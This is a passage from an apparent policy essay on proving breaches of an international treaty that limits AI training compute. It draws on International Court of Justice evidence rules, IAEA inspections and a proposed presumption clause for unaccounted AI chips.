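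A whistleblower's testimony would strengthen the case, but *Corfu Channel* shows its limits. Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines, and called a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The judges treated what he had heard from others as allegation, and wrote that so grave a charge against a state needed more certainty. An engineer who had worked on the run could describe it from personal knowledge, but one who had only heard colleagues talk about it would help only a little without documents.

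### Evidence that neither side wants to show

A may be unwilling to use its best evidence, such as the developer's intercepted messages or reports from an agent on the staff. The International Court of Justice can hear witnesses in private and keep documents from the public, but it has no established procedure for relying on evidence that the opposing side may not see, so A could not use the messages without letting B work out how it had obtained them. A could instead submit a summary by its intelligence service, but the judges could not test it, and they would remember the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

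A would usually do better to give its intelligence to the treaty's agency and let inspectors find their own evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency used intelligence this way in its 1993 dispute with North Korea, when its staff showed its board American satellite photographs of the two suspected waste sites. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on a hostile state's intelligence. An AI agency would face the same objection, so its rules should let it use intelligence to decide where to look, but not to find a breach on intelligence alone.

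A might also consider breaking into the developer's computers. Britain did something comparable in November 1946, when its navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The International Court of Justice unanimously held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty, but still relied on what the sweep had found. A court might likewise accept files that A had stolen, but B could bring its own claim over the theft and would question whether the files were genuine.

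B would have secrets too, some of them legitimate. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the Court may ask a party for any document, but if the party refuses, the Court can only take formal note of the refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not hold this against it. When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide, it asked the Court to obtain complete copies of heavily redacted Serbian defence records. The Court declined, noting in its 2007 judgment that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, particularly from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that it should have pressed for the documents.

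A would have no such tribunal to turn to, so its case could fail if B refused to produce the logs. Other bodies have protected secrets without withholding them entirely. In the disputes over aid to Airbus and Boeing, World Trade Organization panels let approved people read the most sensitive business information only under strict security. Managed access serves the same purpose in chemical inspections by letting a state shield unrelated secrets. The working draft goes further by keeping the data in B's building, where a secure computer would release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether a run had exceeded the limit.

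The drafters must also decide what happens if B refuses even that. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a breach, and that the other parties could presume it conceals a more serious one, as in the control of nuclear weapons. The first rule is safer for A, because A has to prove only the refusal.

### Access, inspectors and the burden of proof

A treaty could address these problems by requiring parties to give access, creating a standing inspectorate, or reversing the burden of proof so that B would have to show it had complied. Each measure would help with a different problem.

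| Gap | Duty to give access | Standing inspectorate | Reversed burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | Helps once someone has the address | Can follow up missing chips and tips from staff, but may still miss the site | Helps if A can show that chips are missing |
| Small or dispersed clusters | Helps at each known site | Can compare records from several countries | Helps only if every site must keep records |
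| More efficient training | No | Can recommend a lower limit | No |
| Capability gained after training | Allows tests of known models | Can repeat the tests | Can require the developer to show that it tested |
| Use inside the developer | Yes, at known developers | Can question staff regularly | Helps if the developer must log its own use |
| Copied weights | No | Can check security and watch deletion | No, because nobody can prove that no copy exists |

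A court is unlikely to reverse the burden of proof on its own. When Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on a shared river, it argued that the need for precaution required Uruguay to prove the mill was safe. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2010. But later that year, in a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had expelled, it held that a claimant need not always prove a negative, since a government that says it followed its own procedures can usually produce the records. By the same reasoning, a court might expect B to produce a licence or an inspection report for a data centre that B admits to having. It could not expect B to prove that no secret data centre existed anywhere in the country. A treaty that required such proof would let any rival put an honest government in the wrong just by accusing it.

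The drafters could avoid that by requiring A to prove a specific fact first. A clause might read: "If a Party cannot account for 1,000 or more AI chips delivered to its territory, it is presumed to have allowed a training run above the limit unless it proves otherwise." B could rebut the presumption by producing the chips with records of their use, or showing that it had sold them abroad.

The 1,000-chip threshold in that clause is a compromise. About 80 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, but large countries will lose track of 80 chips fairly often through theft, resale or clerical error. With 100 chips, B's developer could break the limit in less than ten months without reaching the threshold. For discrepancies below 1,000, the treaty could require extra inspections without presuming a breach. Even at 1,000, a government whose chips had been stolen might be unable to prove it. The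 treaty should let the agency lift the presumption if that government reported the theft promptly and opened its records and likely sites to inspectors.
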